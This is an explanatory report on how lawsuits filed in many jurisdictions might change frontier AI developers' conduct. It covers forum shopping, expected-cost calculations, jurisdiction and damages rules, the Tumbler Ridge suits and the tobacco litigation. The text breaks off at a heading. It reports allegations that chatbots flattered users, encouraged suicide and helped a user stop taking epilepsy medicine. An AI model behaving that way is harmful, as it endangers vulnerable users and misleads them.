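# Lawsuits in many jurisdictions as a way to change how frontier AI companies behave

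## How could a lawsuit change what an AI company does?

Strategic litigation means suing to change conduct, law or policy beyond the remedy for the plaintiff. American civil rights lawyers used it against school segregation, US states used it against cigarette makers (which led to a nationwide settlement in 1998), and environmental groups now use it against oil companies. Since 2024, families of chatbot users, and later some state governments, have brought such suits against makers of AI chatbots. Some of the defendants are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Frontier developers offer much the same products in many countries, so their opponents can often choose among several courts and sue in more than one at once.

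*Conceptualising strategic litigation* (van der Pas, 2021) compares definitions used by campaign groups and legal scholars, and finds that "strategic" has two meanings. Litigants make tactical choices within the case, such as which court to file in or which argument to save for later. They have also chosen litigation over other tools to serve a goal larger than the case. A family that wants only compensation is not being strategic in this second sense, but its case may become strategic on appeal if a campaign group sees its potential and takes it up.

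A forum is the court, state or country that hears a case. Forum shopping means choosing the court most likely to favour one's own side from those that could hear the case. Defendants do it too. The phrase is usually an insult. In *The Unsung Virtues of Global Forum Shopping*, Bookman (2016) recounts that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has equated the global version with fraud. Bookman defends the practice, arguing that a choice of courts makes it more likely that at least one will hear injured people's claims, adds private enforcement where regulators are slow, and gives courts opportunities to reform the law.

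Bookman's main example also shows how suing in several US states differs from suing in several countries. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted to rigging emissions tests, a fraud that affected 11 million diesel cars. American owners sued in many state and federal courts, and owners elsewhere sued in countries from Canada to South Korea. Shareholders could choose between a US federal court and a German one. American courts all operate under one Constitution and one Supreme Court, and a money judgment from one state is generally enforceable in the others. Judges can also place similar cases in a coordinated proceeding, where a single judge handles the pretrial work. Suits in several US states therefore tend to merge into one large negotiation, while suits in different countries mostly proceed separately under each country's own rules. Many countries give plaintiffs far less access to a company's files,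 and a judgment from a country where the company has no assets may be worth little unless courts elsewhere agree to enforce it.

### Who sues, and what they say they want

Injured people and their families have brought the best-known AI cases. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, and Google in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son killed himself. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, sue to enforce consumer protection law. Authors and publishers sue over the use of their work in training. Investors sue as well. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of AI disputes in US federal court opinions, lists shareholders among the litigants. Regulators also sue, and they can lose. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) describes the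 Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) loss in its monopoly case against Meta.

Campaign groups mostly work behind the named plaintiffs, supplying lawyers, technical advice and publicity, and they are open about wanting to influence more than the individual case. The Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit that advised the lawyers in both the Garcia and Raine cases, writes in *Policy in Action* that such suits are "striving to set precedents for how our legal system regulates AI broadly". Its *Litigation Case Study* on the Raine suit sees potential for "industry-wide change". Tech Justice Law, which co-filed the first suits against Character.AI, calls itself a strategic litigation and advocacy organization. Its page *Defending Human Rights and Promoting Transnational Solidarity* says, "As technology companies are transnational, our resistance to tech harms must be too." In 2025 the group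 co-hosted a meeting in Cape Town to coordinate technology litigation between countries.

Human rights lawyers have been testing this idea for longer. The Open Society Justice Initiative (2018), a legal centre that itself litigates, based *Strategic Litigation Impacts* on hundreds of interviews about cases on torture, schooling and indigenous land in eleven countries. It found that filing many cases, or repeated ones, is often more effective than seeking a single landmark judgment, because repetition gradually familiarises judges and the public with an issue. It also argued against scoring cases as simply won or lost, because a case can bring material benefits such as compensation, changes in law and institutions, or shifts in public attitudes, and any of these can happen without the others. These findings give some encouragement to anyone planning suits in many courts, but litigators supplied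 more of the evidence than judges did, and the researchers found few clear patterns across cases. The defendants were also mostly governments, and companies may respond differently because they answer to customers and shareholders and can move their business.

### Expected cost

A lawsuit can reach a company's decisions through five channels: the expected cost of losing, court orders, disclosure of internal documents, pressure on reputation and from investors, and new legislation. Expected cost is the easiest to write down:

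expected cost = sum over all forums of (chance of losing × award × share the plaintiffs can collect) + defence costs

A company that follows this logic takes any precaution that costs less than it is expected to save. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which often works with Tech Justice Law, describes its purpose in nearly these terms, saying it wants to force technology companies to put consumer safety "to the forefront of its economic analysis".

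As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer faces lawsuits in two US states and one foreign country over how its chatbot treats users in crisis. A redesign would cost $85 million and halve its chance of losing each suit.

| Forum | Chance of losing now | Award | Share collectable | Expected payout now | Expected payout after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 30% | $400m | 100% | $120m | $60m |
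| State B | 20% | $200m | 100% | $40m | $20m |
| Country C | 50% | $100m | 40% | $20m | $10m |
| All three | | | | $180m | $90m |

Defence costs are $30 million with or without the redesign, so the redesign cuts the expected cost of the suits from $210 million to $120 million. That saving of $90 million exceeds the redesign's $85 million cost, so the company goes ahead. Without the suit in Country C, the redesign would save only $80 million and the company would leave the product alone. The smallest of the three suits therefore changes the decision, which is the arithmetical argument for suing in many places. The argument holds only if the company makes one redesign for everybody. If it can cheaply change the product for State A's residents alone, it will compare costs and savings separately for each forum.

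A verdict in one jurisdiction can also affect what a company expects in another. If a verdict in State A leads the company to raise its estimated chance of losing in State B from 20% to 40%, the expected payout in State B doubles, and so does the amount the redesign would save there. Courts use this effect in bellwether trials, where one case is tried early to show both sides how similar cases may go. For a company of Google's size, a verdict of a few million dollars matters mainly because it indicates how the remaining claims may go.

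For the threat of a lawsuit to make a company take a precaution, injured people must know what hurt them and be able to afford a suit, the precaution must improve the company's chances in court, and the company must be able to pay. The economist Steven Shavell showed that a party ignores any liability beyond its assets, a point that *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies to young companies selling AI legal advice. A frontier developer has far more money than those firms, but an accident could in principle do more damage than the developer is worth, and liability would give it no reason to guard against the excess.

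The cost of a precaution also includes the revenue the company gives up, which may be the largest part when a risky feature keeps people using the product. This helps explain why Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing Technology Remedies* that damages alone are unlikely to prevent future harm, especially when a company can pay them out of continuing profits. They reviewed nearly 100 past remedies, from tobacco settlements to FTC decrees. The co-authors include lawyers from Tech Justice Law, which asks courts for the kind of orders the paper recommends, but their reasoning is consistent with the formula.

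### Orders, documents, reputation and new laws

A court order changes a company's conduct more directly, because a judge can forbid a practice or require one. The parties to a settlement can also have it entered as a consent judgment, a court order whose breach the court can punish. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, said in Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls* (2026) that settlements can achieve the same policy changes as a statute without being open to legal challenge, since the company has agreed to the terms.

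A court order can change a company's conduct only if the plaintiffs ask for one and are in a strong enough position to get it, its terms are specific enough for an outsider to check, and somebody checks them. Chapman and colleagues recommend an independent monitor with the power to audit, and they warn that employee training on its own may achieve little. In a study of apartheid cited by the Open Society Justice Initiative, the legal scholar Richard Abel concluded that law "can restrain the state but rarely compel it". If the same holds for companies, a judge will find it easier to make an AI company switch off a feature than to make it build a good safety-testing programme.

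Discovery is the stage of a US case in which each side must hand over documents and give testimony. Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, told Bloomberg Law that company files can reveal how managers set "acceptable trade-offs between safety, engagement, and revenue". At a frontier developer, these files would include test results and arguments over whether to release a model. Plaintiffs get them only if the case survives the defendant's motion to dismiss, a request to end it before any evidence comes in. Even then, a secrecy order or an early settlement can keep the files from people outside the case. The files also reveal employees' doubts only if employees wrote them down, which a company that expects to be sued may discourage.

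A lawsuit damages a company's reputation in a way that matters only if users or business customers hear about the case, care about it and have an alternative. Pressure from investors depends on their coming to think that the company is worth less. Volkswagen's market value fell by about $25 billion after it admitted fraud in 2015, as Bookman notes, but investors were reacting to the fraud and everything likely to follow from it, including the lawsuits. The evidence on AI companies is thinner. The Center for Humane Technology counted more than 150 news reports on the Garcia case by June 2025, which shows that the case drew attention but not whether any customer left or any investor complained.

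A case can also lead to legislation by giving lawmakers a story, a witness or a set of documents. Matthew Raine testified at a US Senate hearing on chatbots soon after suing OpenAI. When the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children, one commissioner began his statement with Adam Raine's story, according to the Center for Humane Technology. Those links between lawsuits and government are on the record. It is harder to assess the Center's broader claim that the chatbot bills introduced in seven states in 2025 directly reflect a debate such cases set off. The Center helped run the campaign it is claiming credit for, and many bills never become law.

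This last channel works only if lawmakers can pass a law, and it can backfire. A legislature may respond to a wave of suits with a liability shield, a statute that bars or limits them. Congress may also pass a weak law that displaces stronger state laws, which lawyers call preemption. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that weaker federal regulation of tobacco overrode more assertive state efforts.

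### Three depths of change

Companies can respond to a lawsuit with minor or fundamental changes. The smallest are to warnings and account settings, such as a notice that the chatbot is not a person, a parental control or a stricter default for teenagers. Changes to product design go further, such as changing whether the chatbot remembers intimate conversations or ends a conversation when a user talks about suicide. The most fundamental changes are to how a developer trains, tests and releases its frontier models, including what behaviour training rewards, which dangers the company tests for, and who can stop a launch.

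In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Fortune (2026) reported that it did so "amid mounting lawsuits". Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* lists the group's original suit alongside further cases and investigations by state attorneys general, so it is hard to tell how much any one lawsuit contributed. Meetali Jain, who runs the group, called the age limit a "good first step" in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, but complained in the same statement that the industry habitually makes "minimal product changes" after the damage is done.

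Product design and model training sometimes overlap. Jain wants remedies to move companies away from designs built on engagement or sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter and agree with its user. Sycophancy comes largely from training, so a company that took such a remedy seriously would have to change the model as well as the app around it. The three suits that Tech Justice Law filed against OpenAI in October 2026 also challenge the decision to release the product, but such an allegation is still far from a court order governing future releases.

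The deepest changes, those to training and testing, are harder to bring about through lawsuits because a developer makes most of these decisions before the public has used the model and anyone has been hurt. Bommasani and colleagues call litigation "inherently reactive and piecemeal". At that stage, litigation influences the company mainly through fear of future suits, unless an earlier order or statute already binds it. These changes also cost more. If the invented developer in the table delayed a major model for three months of extra testing, at a cost of, say, $1 billion, and the delay halved its chances of losing, as the redesign did, every award would have to be more than eleven times larger before the delay paid for itself.

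## Which courts can hear a case against a global AI company?

A possible award affects a company's decisions only if some court will hear the case. The plaintiff must first show that the court has personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant, and may then have to persuade the judge that no court elsewhere is much better placed to hear the case. The judge also decides which state's or country's law applies (choice of law). People with similar claims need a procedure for combining them, and if they win, they still have to collect the award.

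### Suing in the United States

General jurisdiction, one of two kinds of personal jurisdiction in American law, lets a court hear any claim against a company, wherever it arose. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), Argentine residents sued the German carmaker in California over its Argentine subsidiary's alleged part in the abuses of the 1976–83 dictatorship. The Supreme Court ruled that the California court lacked jurisdiction because selling many cars in a state does not make a company "at home" there. With rare exceptions, a company is at home only where it is incorporated and where it has its principal place of business. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google those places are Delaware and California, so a plaintiff from anywhere in the world can meet this requirement by suing in San Francisco.

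In other states the plaintiff needs specific jurisdiction, which depends on a link between the claim and what the company did there. *Ford v. Montana* (2021) concerned a fatal crash in Montana. Ford had built the car in Kentucky and first sold it in Washington State, and it argued that nothing it did in Montana had caused the accident. The Supreme Court held that the claim only had to "relate to" Ford's business in Montana, where it advertised, sold and serviced the same model. But each plaintiff's claim needs its own link to the state. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb* (2017), the Court stopped hundreds of patients from other states from joining Californians in a California suit against a New York drug company. Plaintiffs from many states can therefore be sure of suing together in a state court only where the company is at home.

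Online business raised a further problem, because a website is the same for visitors from every state. Brandon Briskin, a Californian, used his iPhone to buy athletic wear from an online shop that processed payments through Shopify, a Canadian company. He alleged that Shopify had put tracking software on his phone and collected his data. A trial judge and three appeal judges held that California's courts had no power over Shopify. In April 2025 a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, reversed that decision. Bloomberg Law explains that the judges asked whether Shopify had aimed its conduct at California, whether the claims arose from that conduct, and whether it was fair to make the company defend itself there. They answered yes to all three questions. They also dropped the "differential targeting" requirement, which had limited such cases to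 companies that singled out the state or had a physical presence in it, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Ninth Circuit Substantially Expands Personal Jurisdiction Over E-Commerce Businesses* (2025). The law professor Eric Goldman criticised the ruling in his post *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (2025).

*Briskin* changes little for a Californian who sues OpenAI in California. It matters more to someone in Oregon or Arizona, and to anyone in the West suing a foreign developer with no American home. A company that holds a user's account and has talked with them for months arguably has a closer link to the user's state than Shopify had to California. A developer that only publishes a model for others to download and run would have a better argument that it did not aim its conduct at anyone in particular.

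### Suing in Europe

EU courts follow a 2012 regulation, the Brussels I Recast, which lets a plaintiff sue a company in the member state where it is based. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic serve most EU users through Irish companies, so plaintiffs can sue those companies in Ireland. If the claim does not rest on a contract, the plaintiff can also sue where the harm happened. Since 1976, the EU's Court of Justice has read this to mean either where the company acted or where the damage occurred, so a Spanish family harmed at home could sue the Irish company in Spain. The American parent company is harder to sue, because each country mostly applies its own rules to defendants from outside the EU. But consumers with a contract claim can use their home courts to sue any business that directs its services to their country, even one based outside the EU.

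The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also lets people sue a company in the country where they live if they believe it has misused their personal data. They can claim for distress as well as lost money, but they must prove that the breach harmed them.

A court that has jurisdiction may still have to apply another country's law. Under another EU regulation, Rome II, judges normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, even if the company made its mistakes elsewhere. For defective products, they look first to the law of the country where the injured person lived, provided the company marketed the product there. So courts in Amsterdam and Dublin would both apply Dutch law to a claim by a Dutch teenager's family.

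Those national laws are about to change. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the EU market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems used over the internet, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even without proof that they were careless. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that appear after the sale if it still controls the product, for example through updates. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can sue the importer instead, which helps if an Irish subsidiary says it did not build the model.

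The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A plaintiff with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the judge must presume that the product was defective. Judges can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. These powers are still much weaker than American discovery, but they move European courts in that direction. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property or lost data. An author whose book a company copied, or a user who suffered discrimination, would have to sue under a different law.

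A directive does not itself create duties between private parties, so each member state has to write this one into national law by 9 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, plaintiffs there have to rely on the existing statute, which judges will interpret in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows. Older products stay under the old rules, but a company that substantially modifies one may bring it under the new rules. Frontier developers replace their models often, so most of what they sell should soon come under the new rules.

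### The news publishers in Ontario

The leading Canadian ruling on jurisdiction over a frontier developer came from a copyright case. In 2024, news companies including the Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail and CBC/Radio-Canada sued OpenAI in Ontario for using their articles to train its models. OpenAI replied that Ontario had no jurisdiction and that the publishers should sue in the United States. In November 2025, Justice Kimmel rejected both arguments for six OpenAI companies and dismissed the claims against four others.

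Under Canadian law, a court can presume jurisdiction on several grounds, including that the defendant does business in the province, committed the wrong there or made a related contract there. Justice Kimmel found all three. *Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies* (2025), by the publishers' law firm, Lenczner Slaght, lists the activities that counted as doing business: OpenAI collected data from Canadian websites, advertised to people in Ontario, signed contracts with them and used their prompts to improve its models. The contract finding concerned the terms of use on the publishers' websites, which the publishers argue OpenAI accepted when its software visited the pages.

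A critical analysis on Barry Sookman's blog (2025) objects that OpenAI's activities in Ontario were purely virtual, and that the Supreme Court of Canada had in later cases required a physical presence. It also notes that the judge did not decide whether Canada's Copyright Act covers copying that happened abroad. Despite the first objection, the Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, as The Canadian Press reported in *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). In October, before that ruling, a coalition that includes Canada's largest newspapers filed a second suit, this one against Anthropic, according to *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

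The undecided point has since defeated a claim against Meta. On 24 November the Federal Court, a separate court that also hears copyright claims, struck out a class action by four authors over the company's Llama models. According to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026), it did so because Meta had done the copying and training in the United States. A court can therefore have jurisdiction over a company and still find that the statute does not cover its conduct. This may be a bigger obstacle than jurisdiction for claims about training, which often takes place in one country on material from many others.

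### Why foreign plaintiffs choose California

Canadian publishers fought to keep their case in Ontario, but families affected by a Canadian school shooting sued OpenAI in California. In February 2026 an 18-year-old shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier over conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who was badly wounded, first sued in British Columbia, then withdrew and joined other families in filing in California. British Columbia's government also sued there in September. By November OpenAI faced 41 Tumbler Ridge suits in federal court in San Francisco, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026).

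The families' lawyer, John Rice, explained why they are suing in California in *Broader remedies, no caps on damages* (Mach, 2026). British Columbia's wrongful-death statute mostly replaces income that the dead person would have provided, so parents who lose a child recover almost nothing. Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at about C$475,000, even for the worst injuries, and the country's largest punitive award is C$1.5 million. California caps neither wrongful-death nor pain-and-suffering damages outside medical malpractice. Jay Edelson, the families' American lawyer, expects to ask a jury for more than US$1 billion. He said even that award would not make "a big dent" in the company's finances, and that the main goal was to get "a dangerous product off market" (*Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI*, The Canadian Press, published by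 CFJC Today, 2026). He also said that suing where the witnesses are would speed up the case.

Two other 2026 suits took the same route. In June, Kristie Carrier, a Canadian, sued OpenAI in San Francisco's state court over the suicide of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old developer who lived in Montréal, according to CP24's *Canadian mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). Her lawyers include Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sued by mother of Montréal woman who died by suicide* (2026). In October, the parents of Bowen Wan, whom Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes as a Chinese national, sued in the same court. They allege that ChatGPT helped her stop taking her epilepsy medicine. They want punitive damages and an order changing how ChatGPT handles medical advice,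 according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). The Wan case is not entirely foreign, because a medical examiner for King County, Washington, ruled on her death. Washington State generally does not allow punitive damages, so California may offer these parents an advantage too.

A court in the company's home state has jurisdiction over it but may still dismiss the case. Under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, an American judge can do so if a court elsewhere is much more suitable. OpenAI told Ontario's judges that the publishers' case belonged in the United States, but it has asked the California court to send the Tumbler Ridge families to Canada. In its motions, OpenAI argues that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's policing, mental-health care and schools (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler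 Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). It also says that much of the evidence is in British Columbia, where a California court has no power to demand it (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). The families answer that nearly everyone who reviewed the shooter's account worked in California. British Columbia's attorney general gave a similar reason for suing there, saying that the decision not to call the police was made in the United States (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). McIntyre reported no ruling on OpenAI's request by 19 November.

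Precedent gives OpenAI a serious argument. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the Supreme Court sent claims over a Scottish air crash to Scotland, holding that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less weight and that smaller damages abroad are normally no reason to keep a case. California's state courts can also decline to hear foreign plaintiffs. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), the California Supreme Court let a judge pause claims by Norwegian and Swedish families against a Californian maker of heart valves so that they could sue at home. In Canada, Ontario's Court of Appeal agreed in April 2026 that Tanzanians should not sue Barrick Gold in Ontario over alleged torture at a mine in Tanzania, because the witnesses and evidence were in Tanzania (Polyzogopoulos 2026, *Court of Appeal Summaries*). The Tumbler Ridge families have a better case for staying in California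 than any of these plaintiffs had for their chosen courts if the judge sees the central event as a decision made in a San Francisco office. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled in 2005 that courts with jurisdiction over an EU-based defendant cannot decline it on grounds of convenience.

Even if the families' cases stay in California, the judge may apply British Columbia's law to their damages. California's courts ask whether the two laws differ, whether each government has a real interest in applying its own, and whose interest would be harmed more if its law were not applied. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), the family of a Mexican man killed on a California road was not bound by Mexico's cap on damages, because the cap existed to protect Mexican defendants and the defendants were Californians. OpenAI is not Canadian, so the same reasoning would help the families. But *Hurtado* involved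 an accident in California, and in *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010) the state's Supreme Court gave more weight to the place of the injury and applied an Oklahoma law that protected the defendant. Rice's comparison of damages is accurate but incomplete, because filing in California does not by itself entitle his clients to California's remedies.

### What users have agreed to

AI companies try to choose in advance where users can sue them, through their terms of service. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for most users outside Europe sent disputes to private arbitration and barred class actions, unless the user opted out within 30 days of opening an account. Other disputes went to courts in San Francisco. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms did not generally require arbitration, but they also specified San Francisco's courts and California law. Both companies had separate terms for Europe, where EU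 law protects a consumer's right to sue at home. Canadian judges can also refuse to enforce a company's choice of court. In *Douez v. Facebook* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada let a woman from British Columbia bring a privacy claim there, although Facebook's terms required her to sue in California.

An arbitrator can award money, but usually in private and for one person at a time. The hearing produces no public record of the company's files and no precedent, so arbitration lacks much of a lawsuit's strategic value. But an arbitration clause binds only people who agreed to it. The people wounded in Tumbler Ridge are not bound by the shooter's agreement to ChatGPT's terms, and the newspapers whose articles OpenAI copied never accepted those terms. Attorneys general sue for the public under their own legal powers, so a user's agreement to arbitrate does not stop the states that have sued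 OpenAI. The position of families of users who died is less clear. The clause may apply to a claim that belonged to the dead user, but courts differ on whether it binds parents who sue for their own loss. Minors can often cancel contracts they have signed, which gives the parents of teenagers another way to avoid arbitration.

### Suing as a group

A user with a small loss has little reason to sue alone, so whether a company faces a serious threat often depends on the procedure for combining claims.

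| Procedure | Who sues | Whose claims it covers | What the court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| US class action | One or more members of the group | For damages, everyone in the group who does not opt out | Damages, changes in conduct |
| State attorney general's suit | The state | The state's public, with no need to form a class | Penalties, repayment, changes in conduct |
| Dutch collective action | A non-profit foundation or association | Residents who do not opt out; people abroad normally have to opt in | Damages, changes in conduct |
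| EU representative action | A consumer body with government approval | Varies by country; for compensation, consumers living elsewhere must opt in | Compensation or refunds, an end to the practice |

A US class action for damages can proceed only if the questions its members share outweigh those that differ between them. It suits claims over copied books or subscription charges. Claims over suicides and psychological injuries are a poor fit because users' histories and conversations differ, so families usually file separately and rely on a coordinated proceeding. A state attorney general avoids this problem because the state can seek penalties for a deceptive practice without proving how it affected each person.

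The Dutch system, in force since 2020, is the closest in Europe to the American one. A foundation can claim damages for everyone affected if it is properly run, represents enough of them and shows a sufficient link between the claim and the Netherlands. In December 2025 the Court of Justice allowed a court in Amsterdam to hear foundations' claims against Apple on behalf of App Store users throughout the country. The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since 2023, requires every member state to allow a form of collective claim for breaches of listed EU laws, including data protection, product liability and the AI Act. Countries differ in how easily they let groups claim money. The losing side usually pays the winner's costs, so an organisation needs a funder who will accept that risk.

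### Collecting on a win

EU countries enforce one another's money judgments with few exceptions, much as American states do, so a Dutch award against OpenAI's Irish company can be collected in Ireland. Enforcing a European judgment in the United States is harder. No treaty requires it, but most states, including California, have statutes that let their courts enforce foreign money awards if the foreign proceedings were fair. Those statutes do not cover fines or orders to change a product. European courts often refuse to enforce American awards of punitive damages.

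Plaintiffs can win a judgment against a global company and still fail to collect it, as happened with Chevron. Ecuador's courts ordered the oil company to pay about $9.5 billion for pollution, but Chevron had no significant assets left there. A New York judge found in 2014 that the plaintiffs' lawyers had obtained the judgment by fraud and barred them from collecting in the United States, and Canadian courts later refused to let the plaintiffs take the assets of Chevron's Canadian subsidiary. Frontier developers are more exposed than Chevron was, because they earn subscription income in almost every large market and would have to give up that income to escape a judgment there. A court can also enforce an order about the product without help from foreign courts if it can fine a local subsidiary until the subsidiary complies.

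### The arithmetic of many courts

Suppose a claim has only a 10% chance in any one court, and plaintiffs bring it in nine. If the results are independent, the chance of losing everywhere is 0.9 multiplied by itself nine times, or about 39%. The chance of at least one win is therefore

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61%

Plaintiffs who sue in many jurisdictions would more likely than not win at least one case, even if they would probably lose any given one. But the chance of winning two or more is only about 23%, and a single win may come in a court that can award little or in a jurisdiction where the company has no assets to seize.

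Real cases share facts, experts and legal arguments, so their outcomes are correlated. Suppose the central argument has a 50% chance of being unsound, in which case it fails everywhere. If it is sound, each court has a 20% chance of accepting it. Each court still has a 10% chance overall of ruling for the plaintiffs, but the chance of at least one win falls to about 43%. If all nine cases depend on one question that every court will answer the same way, the chance of at least one win is 10%, and the eight extra suits add legal costs without raising it.

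An early loss can also weaken the cases that follow. If a loss in the first court would cut the chance in each of the other eight from 10% to 5%, the overall chance of at least one win drops from 61% to about 40%. Judges read each other's decisions even when they don't have to follow them. Meta had already made its argument about training in the United States when authors sued it in British Columbia and Quebec, according to Entangled Text, and it can now point to a Federal Court judge who agreed. A loss on appeal does more damage because it binds every lower court in that system. It also lowers what the company will pay to settle elsewhere and may deter funders.

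In American courts, a plaintiff who was not part of an earlier case is not bound by its result, but judges sometimes stop a company that lost on an issue from arguing it again against a different plaintiff. The Supreme Court approved this practice in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), leaving trial judges to decide when it would be fair. Campaign groups therefore have reason to bring their strongest case first, in the court most likely to accept it, but they cannot stop others from filing a weaker case and getting a ruling sooner.

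## What did the tobacco lawsuits change?

Smokers and their families sued American cigarette makers hundreds of times from 1954 onwards, and for four decades the companies paid them nothing. In the 1990s the states sued over much the same conduct, and in 1998 the companies agreed to the largest civil settlement in American history. Economists have since measured the settlement's effects on prices, smoking, advertising and profits, which makes tobacco the best-documented case of many governments suing one industry at once.

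### Why smokers kept losing

The companies denied that cigarettes caused cancer or that nicotine was addictive, and they also argued that smokers had chosen to smoke. The second argument was hard to reconcile with the first, but it worked with juries, especially after packs began to carry health warnings in 1966. The industry also spent almost without limit on lawyers, and either won at trial or got the verdict overturned on appeal (Leckrone 2023, *Mississippi Settles Lawsuit with Cigarette Makers*).

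Tobacco companies refused to settle, even when a settlement would have cost less than a trial. A company that expects thousands of similar claims can save money overall by overspending on the first few. American injury lawyers usually pay a case's costs themselves and earn a share of any award, so expensive cases deter them from bringing more. Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker with lung cancer, sued in 1983. A jury awarded her widower $400,000 in 1988, an appeals court overturned the award, and the family gave up in 1992, after their lawyers had spent millions of dollars. Even if the verdict had stood, a one-third fee would have been about $133,000. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote in a memo from those years that the company won by making the other side spend all its money.

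### Mississippi looks for a judge

In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued thirteen tobacco companies for what the state had spent treating smokers, mostly through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Because the plaintiff was the state and not a smoker, the companies could not say that the plaintiff had chosen the risk. If a government sued an AI developer over its own costs, the developer would have the same difficulty in blaming adult users for trusting a chatbot.

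The claim still looked legally weak. Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, point out that the state had to prove the same wrongdoing that individual smokers had failed to prove. The companies could also have argued that smoking saves governments money, because smokers die younger and collect less in pensions. Viscusi, who has testified for the industry as an expert witness, had estimated a net saving of 32 cents a pack nationally. Mississippi attacked this argument before the companies had made it, calling a credit for early deaths "utterly repugnant to a civilized society".

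Moore could not afford a long fight, so he hired private lawyers who paid the costs for a share of any winnings. The other states that sued made similar deals. This largely defeated the industry's strategy of exhausting its opponents, since lawyers who might earn hundreds of millions of dollars could afford to lose a few years' expenses. A partial count of the lawyers' fees by the US Chamber of Commerce in 2001 reached $11 billion.

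Moore also chose his court to avoid a jury, because juries had been unwilling to rule against tobacco companies. He filed in one of Mississippi's chancery courts, which mostly handle claims for fair repayment and court orders, and where a judge normally decides alone. The Los Angeles Times' *Mississippi High Court Allows Suit Against Tobacco Firms* reports that the industry objected to the venue. The industry's petition to the state's Supreme Court also argued that only the governor, who opposed the suit, could sue over Medicaid money. In *Corr-Williams Tobc Co vs. State of MS* (1997), the justices refused to intervene. They wrote that nobody had shown that the chancery court lacked jurisdiction, and they left the question of Moore's authority for an appeal after the trial. The companies settled first, so no appeal court decided that question.

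The ruling helped cut Philip Morris's market value by more than $9 billion that day, even though it did not decide whether cigarette makers had done wrong. A damaging memo released by a lawyer in a Florida case also contributed to the fall. Other states may find Moore's choice of court hard to copy, and Mississippi itself might too. In a later Medicaid suit against pharmacies, the state's Supreme Court kept the case in a circuit court, where the defendants could have a jury, according to Legal Newsline's *Mississippi Supreme Court rules state's Medicaid suit against pharmacies to stay*.

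### Minnesota wants the files

Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, sued the tobacco companies in August 1994 and built his case around their internal documents. By February 1997 his lawyers had obtained more than 28 million pages, and a federal prosecutor told the judge that some of what they had learned would help a criminal investigation of the industry. The companies fought hardest to withhold about 39,000 documents that they described as confidential legal advice. The judge ordered them to hand these over because he found that the companies had used their lawyers to conceal wrongdoing. In April 1998 the US Supreme Court declined to block the order.

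Humphrey settled the next month, as the trial was ending, and insisted on a consent judgment that opened the files to the public. Under that judgment and the national settlement that followed, companies had to release an estimated 40 million pages, and most of the companies had to keep them on public websites until 2010, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. Every later case cost less to bring because a smoker's lawyer no longer had to pay for years of discovery. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* found that companies still withhold papers that they classify as trade secrets or legal advice.

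Later plaintiffs suing a frontier AI developer would benefit in the same way only if an earlier plaintiff refused to settle in secret, as Humphrey did.

### From four states to fifty

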